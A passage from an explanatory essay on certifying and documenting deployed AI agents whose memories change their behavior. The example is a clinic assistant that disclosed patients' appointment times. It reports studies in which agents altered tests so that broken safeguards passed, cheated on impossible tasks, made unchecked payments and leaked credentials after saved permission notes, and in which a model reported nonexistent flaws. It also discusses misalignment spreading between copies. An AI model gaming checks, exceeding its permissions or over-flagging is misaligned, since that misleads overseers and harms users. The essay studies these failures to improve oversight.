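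Rare cases are another difficulty. One interviewee described a health program that used people's steps to detect certain illnesses and had performed well in testing. The developers discovered only after its release that it could not interpret the movements of a person with a rare illness. They had at first suspected a faulty sensor. More frequent tests would have helped only if the test data included someone with that illness.

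Interviewees reported that changing one part of a learning system often means reassessing the whole system, and that this expense is a major reason companies avoid systems that learn continuously. The available monitoring tools were expensive and detected deviations only after they occurred. A certificate that lapsed after a bad result would limit further harm at Elm but would not prevent the first disclosure.

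Some of these findings may be out of date. Brecker and colleagues conducted the interviews between August and November 2022, before companies could easily use a language model to read thousands of an assistant's replies and flag suspicious ones. But using one AI system to check another introduces its own errors, which ETSI requires providers to include when they estimate a measurement's uncertainty.

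### Failures outside the metrics

A continuous assessment can run every hour and still miss a failure that its metrics don't cover. Suppose the clinics' vendor had adopted the scan from ETSI's support assistant. If Elm's reply to the man contained only a day and an hour, the scan would have found nothing wrong with it. The scan might also have flagged a proper message that greeted a patient by name.

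How providers select requirements makes such gaps more likely. ETSI instructs them to use standards and guidelines that they can turn into metrics and audit continuously. Automation requires this, but it favors whatever is easy to count. The vendor could easily measure how quickly the assistant replies, but would find it much harder to measure whether the assistant recognizes that an elderly patient doesn't want her son to know about an appointment.

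Supporters can reply that the metrics can change. Under ETSI's procedure, providers use the results of earlier assessments to revise their measurements. After the disclosure at Elm, the vendor could add a check that compares the recipient of every appointment time with the patient's file, and apply it to all its customers within days. With an annual audit, the other customers would get the check later. Even with continuous certification, though, somebody may have to suffer a new kind of failure before the vendor starts to measure it.

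Dynamic certification offers a better answer, because testers in the transitional stage search for failures they have not yet seen. The vendor could regularly take a snapshot of a copy's state and have testers pose as relatives, insurers and former employees. They might discover the note at Elm before a real caller exploited it. Such testing depends on human or machine ingenuity, so it could miss some problems. It would still usefully supplement the fixed metrics, and a certification scheme could require both.

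### One certificate for many copies

A certificate for the vendor's product may also reveal little about the copy at one clinic. ETSI designed its assessments for one system at a time, and its sample reports identify a system by name and version. A single report could therefore cover both clinics, and averaging their results could hide a serious problem at one of them.

Suppose 1,000 clinics use the assistant and send equal numbers of messages. At 999 of them, 0.3% of messages give appointment details to the wrong person, while at Elm the figure is 10%. The average is

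(999 × 0.3% + 1 × 10%) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.31%

With a threshold of 0.5%, the vendor passes easily. 20 clinics could have Elm's problem before the average exceeded the limit. Their patients would be more than 30 times as likely as others to have their details disclosed, and the product would still have a valid certificate based on the previous week's data.

Brecker and colleagues found a similar concern among their interviewees, that an AI service's certificate may not apply when the service runs on another customer's data or in another setting. One manager of AI audits explained that the organization using the service would then have to provide its own evidence that it can use the service as intended.

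The vendor could reduce the problem by calculating the metric for each clinic and reporting how many clinics exceed the threshold. The vendor's certificate could then depend on the worst results as well as the average, and each clinic could receive its own status. ETSI's procedure already lets the provider of a finished product incorporate the status of another supplier's component. Similarly, a clinic's status could combine the vendor's tests of the shared release with checks on the clinic's own memory and permissions.

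The list of evidence would also need to be more specific. ETSI's list for systems in use includes logs, model weights, user inputs, outputs, configuration files and change logs. It does not name an agent's memory, but it is open-ended, so a provider could add it. Certifying each copy would also require many more tests, since a small clinic may send too few messages in a week to distinguish a rate of 0.3% from one of 0.5%.

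### The incentives of self-assessment

In a self-assessment, one company chooses the metrics, sets the thresholds, runs the measurements and records the result. The clinics' vendor would have an interest in passing. It could set a lenient threshold, test for leaks that its product rarely produces, or measure infrequently, since ETSI leaves the schedule to the provider. It could also accept a risk, which under ETSI's procedure removes that risk from the assessment.

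The procedure places some limits on this. The vendor must document its reasons for each threshold, and under ETSI's process stakeholders review and approve the method before the first assessment. As under an FDA plan, the vendor commits to its thresholds in advance. In this procedure, software then checks the results against them and stores the outcome, whereas a human auditor might be more flexible with a friendly client. These safeguards work best if the stakeholders include customers and patients, who have less reason than the vendor to approve a lenient test.

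External assessment would help more. Brecker and colleagues note that people consider external assessments more reliable than internal ones because the assessor is independent. But that independence is limited if the assessor sees only what the provider sends. Under ETSI's certification route, the certification body works from the provider's evidence and metric documentation, so it may apply the rules correctly to a badly chosen sample.

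A certification body could rely less on the vendor by sending its own test messages to deployed copies without telling the vendor when. It would need access to customers' systems and a way to keep its fictional patients out of the assistant's memory. If the body had sent Elm's copy a request from a fictional patient's son in May, it could have discovered the note's effect four months before the man asked about his mother.

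## The case for records that follow each deployed agent

A secret test in May could have revealed that Elm's copy was disclosing appointment times, but not why. An investigator needs a record of this copy's history after March to learn who prompted the note that led to the disclosures and which replies have relied on it since.

Supporters of such records agree that documentation should continue after release, but they differ on whether it should track the product, as an early proposal suggested, or each piece of information an agent stores, as a newer one does.

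### Reward Reports

A Reward Report describes what an AI system is optimizing for, and the developer keeps revising the report for as long as the system is in use. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) designed the format in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* for systems that learn from feedback. In reinforcement learning, the reward is the numerical score that a system learns to maximize. The format also suits an ordinary model that its developer retrains on user data, since that developer has also chosen a goal and a source of feedback.

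Gilbert and colleagues want developers to document every route by which feedback reaches a system. Control feedback is the clinics' assistant reacting to each message it reads. Behavior feedback occurs when receptionists' corrections change how the assistant answers later messages. Exogenous feedback comes from changes in the assistant's surroundings, and no developer can fully plan for it. For example, if patients' children learn that Elm's assistant gives out appointment times, more of them will write to it.

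Even if a developer publishes a new model card with every version, the cards leave out why it chose a learning method, what it expected from that method and what evidence would change its mind. Customers also often reach a model through an interface that looks the same after the model has changed.

The main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot with long-term memory, released in August 2022. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report on it with help from Meta's team.

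| Part of the report | What it covers | Entry for BlenderBot 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **System details** | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | Meta AI; training began on June 15, 2022; no single contact for feedback |
| **Optimization intent** | The goal, the measures of success and known failures | Hold a conversation, learn from users' votes and stay safe; Meta has not settled which comes first |
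| **Institutional interface** | Who is affected and how they can object | Users can inspect the chatbot's memory, but can contest a reply only by voting it down |
| **Implementation** | How the developer defines the reward, collects data and retrains | Meta plans to retrain on users' conversations, but has published no timetable |
| **Evaluation** | Tests, and how well they predict behavior in use | Paid testers held 15-message conversations; users gave a positive vote only about 4% of the time |
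| **System maintenance** | How often to revise the report, which events require it, and a changelog | No schedule, no stated triggers, and no changes by January 2023 |

An outsider can learn from the gaps in the last column that Meta had not announced what would make it retrain the chatbot. The report also explains why the votes are weak evidence. If users vote only on very good or very bad replies, the chatbot could be unhelpful far more often than the votes suggest.

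Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other documents, because the developer gives the reason for each change and revisits its earlier expectations. Their hypothetical traffic system illustrates this better than BlenderBot 3 does. The system guides self-driving cars near a freeway exit to prevent stop-and-go traffic, and its report contains the reward formula:

reward = v* − |v* − v| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following time)

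Here v* is the desired traffic speed, 25 meters per second, and v is the actual speed. A controlled car has a shortfall if it follows the car ahead by less than one second. If traffic moves at 20 meters per second and one car follows by 0.6 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.04 = 19.96. After deployment, the average reward was lower than simulations predicted. The designers found that their 500-meter simulated road was too short for traffic waves to form, so they extended it to 800 meters. With the reason in the changelog, a later engineer would know not to shorten the road again to save computing time.

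There is little evidence that Reward Reports have been adopted. Gilbert and colleagues set up a public repository where volunteers can contribute reports. ETSI's *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025) reviews 13 documentation schemes, including model cards and system cards, but not Reward Reports. Some companies may keep similar documents internally.

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, argue that model cards would be almost useless for explaining BlenderBot 3, because its many component models depend on one another and on users' feedback. But they concede that Reward Reports, a format one of them helped create, do not track performance over time either. They suggest adding regular snapshots of performance on a standard set of tests.

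Even with those snapshots, a Reward Report would cover the product as a whole, so Elm and Quay would share the same report. The assistant's vendor changed nothing between March and September, so its changelog for those months could be blank. A careful vendor might add that customers' corrections sometimes weaken the privacy rules. That would give the regulator a good lead, but she still couldn't tell whether corrections had weakened the rules at Elm.

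### Six questions about one memory

A record that distinguishes the two clinics has to describe what each copy has stored. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry information from one task to the next, describes each stored item along six axes. The items include permissions, login credentials, open tasks and audit logs as well as memories. The table applies the axes to Elm's note, with invented details where the story so far has none.

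| Axis | Question | Elm's note about relatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority** | Who or what permits this item to influence an action? | Two receptionists' corrections; the manager never approved it |
| **Scope** | Which users, tasks, tools and periods does it apply to? | Every patient at Elm, with no end date |
| **Mutability** | Can someone revise, replace or lock it, and does it fade with time? | The manager can edit it; the assistant can merge it with other notes; it does not expire |
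| **Provenance** | Which source, time and processing produced it? | Eleven corrections between March 24 and April 17, which the assistant condensed into one sentence |
| **Recoverability** | Can someone undo the item and the decisions that followed from it? | Deleting it may prevent further disclosures, but nobody can recall the replies already sent |
| **Actionability** | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A policy, because it permits disclosures that the assistant would otherwise refuse |

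The answers affect one another. The manager can see from the provenance entry that the note came entirely from the front desk, so she knows that nobody responsible for privacy approved it. Ding and colleagues also argue that the more an item can do, the stronger its controls should be. A wrong note about a pharmacy's opening hours is a nuisance, but Quay's procedure for the insurer's forms is a skill, and an error in it could produce false claims.

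Ding and colleagues want every action to link to the stored items that justified it. If Elm's copy had kept such links, the regulator could list every reply that relied on the note, and the clinic could notify the patients who received them. Without the links, someone would have to read months of messages and guess which replies the note influenced.

Most of this record would take the clinic little effort, because the assistant's software already has the time, the source messages and the affected patients when it saves a note, and could fill in those fields automatically. Authority would take more, because somebody at Elm has to decide whether a receptionist may change a privacy rule.

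### What researchers study about agent memory

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages of agent memory they address, with some works counted under several stages. Retrieval appeared in 269 works and writing in 200, but auditing appeared in 88 and forgetting in 66. Only 27 works (6%) offered a way to roll back decisions that stored information had affected, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. Authority was the least studied axis, with 72 works. Researchers therefore know much more about helping agents remember information than about establishing who was entitled to provide it.

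The counts come from a selected collection, so they don't measure the whole field. The selection probably favored the neglected topics, because many of the searches targeted authority, deletion and rollback. A second coder checked 236 works without seeing the first coder's labels, and the two agreed on 82% of the stage labels and 74% of the axis labels. The gap is also narrowing. Works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback made up 12% of the collection's 2023 entries and 46% of its 2026 entries.

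Rollback may be rare because few agents need it. If an assistant remembers the wrong font for a newsletter, the user can correct it. Ding and colleagues accept this for disposable information, but not for information that persists and has serious consequences. Elm's manager could overwrite the note in a minute, but that wouldn't identify the patients whose details the assistant had already disclosed.

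### What AOEP-v0 found missing

Ding and colleagues built a pilot, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol (AOEP-v0), to test whether memory software keeps the necessary records. It puts the software through a sequence of events, such as a restart, a deletion request, a withdrawn permission or contradictory instructions from two people. The software then answers neutral questions about the current state, and a separate program checks the answers against fixed rules.

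Each event includes information that a plain text memory lacks, such as a counter that increases whenever permissions change, a trust level for the source, and links to any earlier entries that the new one replaces or contradicts. If Quay's manager withdrew her permission for unreviewed claims, the counter would go up, and the assistant could see that an old task relied on a permission that no longer applied.

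The protocol scores duties and prohibitions separately. Duties include recording a deletion, reporting a conflict between two users and logging a rollback. Prohibitions include revealing deleted information. A combined score would overrate software that keeps no memory, since such software can't leak anything.

| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Prohibitions respected, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
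| Three systems that store the original text | 7 each | 40 each |
| Imitation of Mem0, which stores short extracted facts | 4 | 38 |
| The actual Mem0 package | 3 | 36 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |

The three text systems retrieved memories in different ways but failed to perform the same duties. They could detect that a user had deleted something because the text included the request, but they didn't maintain a current permission number, a list of unresolved conflicts or a log of reversals. Mem0 did worse because it discarded much of the information about permissions, sources and deletions when it condensed events into short facts. In one case, it retrieved a billing address that the user had deleted.

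The trial was small, with nine main scenarios, and the reference program got full marks because its creators designed it to follow the rules. The language models that read the memories were also small, with at most eight billion parameters in the main comparison. A leading model from late 2026 might work out more from the same text. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether Mem0 would improve with the missing fields added, so the trial does not show that Mem0's method is unsuitable. It does support a modest requirement that memory software store permissions, sources, conflicts and reversals explicitly, so nobody has to infer them later.

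Ding and colleagues reviewed the official documentation for several commercial products, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, and found that people can already inspect, edit or delete memories. The documentation was less clear about where derived memories come from and how to trace a decision back to them.

### Replaying a decision

A record is much more useful if an investigator can replay the decision it describes. To replay the September reply, the regulator would need the model version, the vendor's instructions, the memories the assistant retrieved, the calendar entry it read that day, and the versions of its tools.

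In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, she needs to draw again from p(y | z_E, x), where z_E is the state of Elm's copy in September and x is the man's message. One draw isn't enough because the reply is partly random. Suppose she loads a snapshot of the copy into a sealed test system, sends the message 200 times and gets the appointment time in 190 replies. She then removes the note and repeats the test, and only two replies disclose the time. This would be strong evidence that the note caused the disclosure.

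The list of retrieved memories matters because an agent usually reads only part of its store. Elm's copy might have 400 notes and retrieve six for a given message. If the note about relatives was not among the six, the regulator should look for another cause.

The software around the model can also affect an agent's behavior. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same written rules in different ways. Agents using a DeepSeek model followed one rule in all four runs in OpenAI's Codex, in two of four runs in each of two other programs, and in no runs in a fourth program. In Anthropic's Claude Code, renaming the rules file from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md reduced compliance with several rules from four runs out of four to none, because the program ignores files with the second name. Four runs are too few for precise rates, but an investigator who had only the model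 version and the text of the rules would have missed the cause of these differences.

Zhang and colleagues blame the common practice of having agent software assemble the model's reading material for each task without keeping a record of it. Their system, Memorix, permanently stores every version of a file under an identifier calculated from its contents, so each edit creates a new version. Memorix combines selected versions into a folder with its own identifier, which a run can record to identify the material the agent received.

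If the clinics' assistant worked this way, its memory folder at Elm might have been version 17 before it saved the note and version 18 afterwards. If a later reply were labeled "version 18", an investigator could compare the two versions and find the new sentence. The manager could also restore version 17 by moving a pointer. Memorix reuses files that haven't changed, so keeping many versions takes relatively little space.

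Vendors may have their own reasons to adopt such a design. Agents with Memorix solved 64.6% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 59.6% for agents with the best rival memory system and 44.4% for agents without memory. Version records also help agents avoid outdated instructions. On tasks that used the programming library Torch, agents passed 75.6% with documentation for the right version, 71.1% with no documentation, and 37.8% with documentation for the wrong version.

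Memorix alone would not be enough for the clinics. Zhang and colleagues designed it for software projects, where most tasks need the same material, but a clinic's assistant needs different notes for each patient. The folder's identifier also doesn't show which files the agent opened. Other tools save the messages and tool results from each step of a run, and a vendor could combine the two methods.

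A complete replay also requires the old model. OpenAI has withdrawn o3 and o4-mini from production. If the clinics' vendor lost access to its March model, the regulator could still read the note but could not repeat the test. A documentation standard could require vendors to keep old models available to investigators for as long as they keep the records.

Replaying an agent from a saved state must not repeat its original actions. Ding and colleagues describe research on agents that resume from a saved state and resend requests because the saved state doesn't show that they already sent them. If Quay restored its copy to last Tuesday, the assistant might submit Wednesday's claims again. The record of completed actions therefore has to remain intact when a clinic rolls back the rest of the state.

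### Who updates the record

ETSI's documentation guidelines treat documentation as a continuing process that should resume whenever someone retrains, updates or otherwise modifies a system. ETSI finds that current documents often lack the information about updates, modifications and monitoring that authorities need to supervise products on the market. It recommends building documents from small elements that people can revise separately. A state record fits this approach well because a change to one note requires updating only one entry.

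But the guidelines assign most of the writing to the companies that develop and supply AI systems. According to ETSI, customers "typically do not create their own documentation" and should instead check that the supplier has given them enough. At Elm, the customer's staff caused the change without realizing they were modifying anything. It is also uncertain whether a saved note counts as a modification under the guidelines, much as it is under the EU's AI Act. The practical solution is for the vendor's software to create an entry whenever it saves a note, and for the clinic to confirm or reject the entries that affect important rules.

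Customers also make deliberate decisions, such as when Quay's manager stopped reviewing the insurer's claims. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file for recording them. A Policy Card lists the rules for one deployment in a format that both people and software can read. Each rule names an actor, an action, the thing it affects and a condition, and then allows the action, denies it or requires approval from a person. Cards for the two clinics might include these rules:

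| Clinic | Action by the assistant | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Elm** | Disclose an appointment time | The recipient is neither the patient nor someone the patient has authorized | Deny |
| **Quay** | Send a message outside the clinic | Always | Require approval |
| **Quay** | Submit a claim | The claim is for the insurer with the awkward forms | Allow for 90 days |

The time limit in the last row uses the format's rule for exceptions, which must each have a named approver, a reason and an end date. Quay's manager would therefore have to reconsider her decision after three months. The card's other sections cover matters such as monitoring, performance limits and applicable laws. Every card has a version number, so an auditor can compare versions to see what changed. Software can also check a card for errors, such as a plan to delete logs before anyone is due to review them.

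Mavračić considers the Policy Card to be part of the deployed agent, because two agents that use the same model under different cards will behave differently. Unlike a model card or system card, a Policy Card sets out what the agent may do in a particular deployment. It does not record what the agent has learned in that deployment, so a clinic would also need a state record. The two would be most useful together, because a program could compare each new note in the record with the card. At Elm, it would have flagged the note about relatives on the day the assistant saved it.

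Agents do not always follow written rules. In one of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agents had instructions about which of several rules took priority, and none followed the highest-priority rule in any run. A card that the model only reads could fail in the same way. But a vendor can also connect the card to a separate program that blocks forbidden actions, and Mavračić designed the format for this use.

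### Changes that spread between copies

Some problems may be hard to recognize from the record of a single copy. In risk reports, developers assess whether their own AI systems might act dangerously against people's wishes, commonly relying on tests from before deployment. In a May 2026 post, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research argues that a system could pass those tests with largely harmless motivations, develop harmful ones in rare situations during use, and spread them to other copies through material the copies share.

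The group considers this quite unlikely with the systems of early 2026, which were poor at carrying out long plans unnoticed, but expects the risk to grow as systems improve. Its public example is a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. There, a strange persona spread through public posts with no sign of a hidden plan, so the case is better evidence that traits can spread than that dangerous goals will.

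Among the company reports that Redwood Research examined, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos explicitly discussed spread between copies, and its overall risk assessment did not cover it. Redwood Research wants developers to analyze this spread as a separate risk and to assess whether a system's motivations stay stable during deployment.

Ordinary mistakes can spread too, and the same records would help trace them. Suppose Elm belongs to a chain of clinics whose assistants share some notes, and a copy at another branch receives the note about relatives. Staff at that branch never corrected the assistant, so their records would not explain its behavior. If the note's provenance included the copy that first wrote it, the vendor could trace it to Elm and find every other branch that had received it. Someone would need permission to read records from several clinics, which raises privacy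 questions. But without naming patients, the vendor could publish totals such as how many notes had passed between copies and how many of those had weakened a privacy rule.

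## Does a test at release predict behavior after months of use?

Keeping a record for every deployed copy takes work and raises privacy problems, so it is worthwhile only if the history a copy accumulates meaningfully changes its behavior. If Elm's copy were a rare exception, the vendor's test from March would be good enough for nearly every customer. In 2026, several research groups tested for such changes by comparing agents given a history of ordinary work with the same agents without one. The history usually made unsafe behavior more common, in one experiment raising it from under 1% of cases to about 80%, but some models and memory designs showed little change.

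### Why counting violations over time misleads

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent makes more mistakes over months of use. The agent worked through 1,867 emails from an Enron employee's mailbox, in the order they arrived between January 2000 and August 2001. An automated judge counted violations, such as disclosing confidential information or making a commitment without authority.

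Violations accumulated over the months, but they also accumulated for a second agent that had no memory and handled each email as if it were its first. Enron was approaching collapse, so the mailbox received more emails on more sensitive subjects, and any agent would have had more chances to commit violations. The agent with memory committed more violations than the one without, but the graph couldn't show how much of the increase came from its growing memory and how much from the changing emails.

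The same could happen at Elm. If more relatives wrote to the clinic in flu season, disclosures would go up even if the assistant's memory had stopped changing in April.

### Fixed questions and frozen memories

To separate the two effects, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test messages, or probes, the same and changed only the memory. They reset the agent, had it work through the first 200 messages of a history, and took a snapshot of its memory. The agent then answered every probe with read-only access to the snapshot, so the test didn't change the memory. They started again with the first 400 messages, then the first 600, and so on.

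The researchers also ran each probe without memory, using the same model and settings. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. If 14 of 40 probes met all three conditions, the rate of memory-induced violations would be 0.35.

In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, a release test measures p(y | z₀, x), the probability that a copy in its original state z₀ gives reply y to message x. The snapshot method keeps x the same and measures p(y | z, x) for a series of later states z. The clinics' vendor could use it by giving one fresh copy a month of Elm's messages, another two months and a third three months, then asking each when the man's mother has her appointment.

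### How memory design changes the result

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on Enron mailboxes and on two invented histories of about 4,000 messages each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar's office. The rate of memory-induced violations typically rose as the history grew. It reached about 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented histories for designs that search a long history for related material, while the rate for a short-term memory, which keeps only the latest items, often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2. Rates on the Enron emails were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but the designs ranked in the same order.

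A broad search can retrieve related material about the wrong person. When a diabetic patient asks about medication, the agent may include another diabetic patient's treatment in its reply. Summarizing can also introduce claims that nobody made. In one case, an agent processed emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees and summarized the amounts as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

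A short-term memory avoids much of this because it doesn't keep old information. It would have lost Elm's note long before September, but it would also have lost Quay's procedure for the insurer's forms.

To test whether the upward trend depended on the order of the messages as well as their content, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the histories, first in blocks of 50 messages and then message by message. The trend largely remained after the block shuffle, and several designs were still sensitive to the length of the history after the full shuffle. The main exception was a design that arranges memories in a tree; its rate dropped substantially. For most designs, then, a list of a copy's memories would explain more about its behavior than the exact order in which it stored them.

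The best memory design may also depend on how long customers keep the product. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) measured how well several designs recalled facts about six simulated users. One design keeps a short, curated summary and discards whatever doesn't fit. Its recall of early facts fell from 96% after three weeks of history to 72% after nine, while recall rose to 90% for a design that stores each fact with its source. The study tested recall, not safety, on synthetic data, and Spencer publishes a memory library based on this work. But the reversal suggests that a vendor that tests only short histories could choose the wrong design.

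### The same model on two platforms

The software around a model matters too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested programming agents on two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, which store agents' memories in plain text files on the user's computer. In each of 20 tasks, the agent had earlier saved a procedure that would expose passwords or other credentials if reused. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words) of unrelated routine work to the memory. They had planted unique fake credentials, so a text search could detect any exposure without an automated judge.

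Exposures increased with the length of the memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest increase and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 0.10 (2 of 20 tasks) on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 (6 of 20) on SecLaw. With so few tasks, chance may account for part of that difference. None of the agents pointed out that the procedure was unsafe.

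Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest two explanations. A long memory may distract the agent from its safety instructions, and routine notes about configurations and services may make it treat credentials as ordinary text. The added material was both long and about configurations and services, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. A vendor would need to know, because trimming old notes would help if the cause is length but might not if it is subject matter.

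### How reliable the rates are

These figures don't show how often a real office assistant would cause harm. Al-Tawaha and colleagues drew the 40 probes for their main results from messages that had already made at least one memory design fail in a pilot. A random sample of harmless messages showed the same upward trend, but at lower rates.

The automated judge also raised many false alarms. Human labels of whether memory caused a violation matched the judge's in about 91% of 855 pairs of replies, but mostly in the many pairs where nothing was wrong. Human review confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge attributed to memory, including 62% of those at the medical practice and 29% of those at the registrar's office. If those shares held throughout, rates of 0.3 to 0.5 would fall to about 0.19 to 0.31 at the practice and 0.09 to 0.15 at the registrar's office.

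Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the false alarms don't depend on the length of the history and so can't have caused the upward trend. This is plausible for the most common error, in which the judge flagged normal office procedures. It is less convincing for the 16% of disagreements in which the judge mistook a person's own information for somebody else's. That error can occur only if the memory contains information about the person, which becomes more likely as the memory grows. The test with planted credentials is stronger evidence of a trend because it didn't use the judge.

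Among the 855 pairs, the human reviewers considered 83 replies unsafe without memory and 177 unsafe with it, so memory more than doubled the number of unsafe replies in that sample. Unlike the memory-induced rate, this comparison also accounts for cases in which memory made a reply safer.

### Personal preferences in professional tasks

A memory can cause harm even if its contents are true and harmless in themselves. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied the settings agents choose when they operate other programs. In one example, an agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalog, the agent chooses a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one.

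Dabas and colleagues ran 105 such scenarios under three conditions. The agent had no memories of the user's habits, a few neutral ones about everyday life, or a few that showed a trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length and style, which made it possible to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of having any memories at all. The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one, and the measure of drift is

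drift = rate with biased memories − rate with neutral memories

For GPT-5.4, the rate was 0.50 with biased memories and 0.07 with neutral ones, a difference of 0.43. Across eight models, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with biased memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. A handful of memories therefore did little damage unless they were biased. A record that gave only the size of a copy's memory would not show whether its memories were biased.

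Dabas and colleagues describe the scenarios as a worst case. They revised each one repeatedly to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and the biased memories often shared words with the settings. When they swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift, but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. They do not estimate how often such drift happens in real use.

Attempts to prevent it had mixed results. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 0.50 to 0.33. A filter removed every biased memory in the main scenarios, but in a harder set of 50 cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones.

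### Permissions that spread, and newer models that resist

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation like the one at Quay, where the manager stopped reviewing one kind of claim. In the experiment, a user asks an agent to do a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and tells it not to keep asking for confirmation. The agent writes a note about this. In a new session, it gets a task with much higher stakes, such as a $1.2 million payment run that would go to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the payment in all ten trials without the note and made the payment in all ten trials with it.

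In a second experiment, agents first repaired outdated tests for correct code, so changing the test was the right solution. They then received correct tests for code with a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. An agent "hid" the defect if it changed the test so that the broken code passed.

| Model | Acted without a necessary check, before and after one permission note | Hid a broken safeguard, before and after ten repair sessions |
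|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% → 79% | 11% → 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% → 58% | 12% → 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% → 39% | 3% → 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% → 16% | 5% → 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% → 5% | 0% → 5% |

*The middle column covers everyday tasks; the results for programming tasks were similar.*

The permission note affected the newer models much less, and it had almost no effect on Fable 5. This is the best evidence that developers can reduce the problem by changing the model itself. But not every behavior improved. On a separate benchmark of impossible programming tasks, Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and in 74% with its notes, a larger increase than in any older model tested. Fable 5's rate rose from 18% to 19% across all runs, but from 22% to 34% among the runs it finished. A vendor that switches to a newer model while keeping customers' old notes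 therefore needs to test that combination.

Risk did not always increase with more history. Sonnet 5 hid 54% of defects after a single repair session. Opus 4.8 hid 7% after one session, 8% after five, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each figure depends on only six sets of notes, so some of the variation may be due to chance, but a test in one month could be a poor predictor of behavior in the next.

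Reading the notes was also a poor way to predict their effects. An automated judge rated 93% of the permission notes as broader than what the user had said. But even the notes it rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79% of trials, compared with 86% for the broadest. Even if Elm's manager had found only cautious wording in the assistant's notes, she would still have needed to test how the assistant used them.

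The experiments show what a note can do, but not how often ordinary customers cause an agent to write a similar one. Liang and colleagues wrote the histories themselves, loaded the notes automatically at the start of every session, and chose later tasks to which the notes shouldn't apply. Five of their six models come from Anthropic.

### Tracing a change to one memory

After a copy misbehaves, an investigator needs to know which of its memories was responsible. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, look for that memory by replaying the agent's work. They return the agent to the moment before it acted, rewrite one retrieved memory to remove the suspicious part, and run both the original and altered versions of the task to the end. They check whether the edit changed the agent's next action, made an attack fail, removed a rule violation, or turned an unsuccessful task into a successful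 one. Because an agent's behavior is partly random, they repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result.

Their example of a flight-booking agent shows why this works better than reading the memories. The agent retrieves five memories, including a suspicious-looking one that is harmless. An attacker's payment address is in another that looks routine, and only rewriting that memory prevents the agent from leaking the customer's credentials.

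Replay is too slow to use before every action, since an agent that retrieves four memories would need 12 altered replays for each decision. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to predict the results from information available before the agent acts. On their hardest benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of memories caused drift. The predictor caught 55% of these when set to wrongly flag 10% of the others. At those rates, among 1,000 memories it would catch about 23 of the 41 that cause drift and wrongly flag 96. Most of its warnings would be false, but it could help an investigator decide which memories to replay.

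Pan and colleagues tested the method on memories that attackers had planted, so it may work differently on a note written in good faith, like Elm's. Changing one memory at a time can also miss the cause when more than one memory has the same effect. If Elm's copy had saved two notes that each allowed disclosures to relatives, rewriting either one would leave the reply unchanged, and neither would appear to be the cause. An investigator would have to remove both together to see their effect.

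### Evidence that memory can help

Memory often makes agents more useful. In *MemGuard* (2026), agents that built up one memory across a long series of tasks gradually outperformed agents without memory. The experiments measured task success but not safety.

A few results also suggest safety benefits. When Liang and colleagues gave agents full transcripts of the earlier test repairs instead of the agents' own notes, three of the five Claude models hid fewer defects than they did without any memory. The improvements were small (Opus 4.8 went from 5% to 1%), and Sonnet 4.6 got much worse, going from 11% to 45%. Spencer found that no planted false instruction succeeded in 42 trials when the memory recorded outsiders' claims as claims and included who had made them. Some trials failed when the memory stored the same claims as plain facts. Recording the source of a memory may therefore protect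 the agent as well as help an investigator.

The research probably understates such benefits, because most experiments began with histories that the researchers expected to cause trouble. Quay's copy, by contrast, had learned to ask the manager before writing to anyone outside the clinic, which prevented a disclosure in September. Caution can also spread too far. After users asked for tougher criticism, Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

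### Simulations and field data

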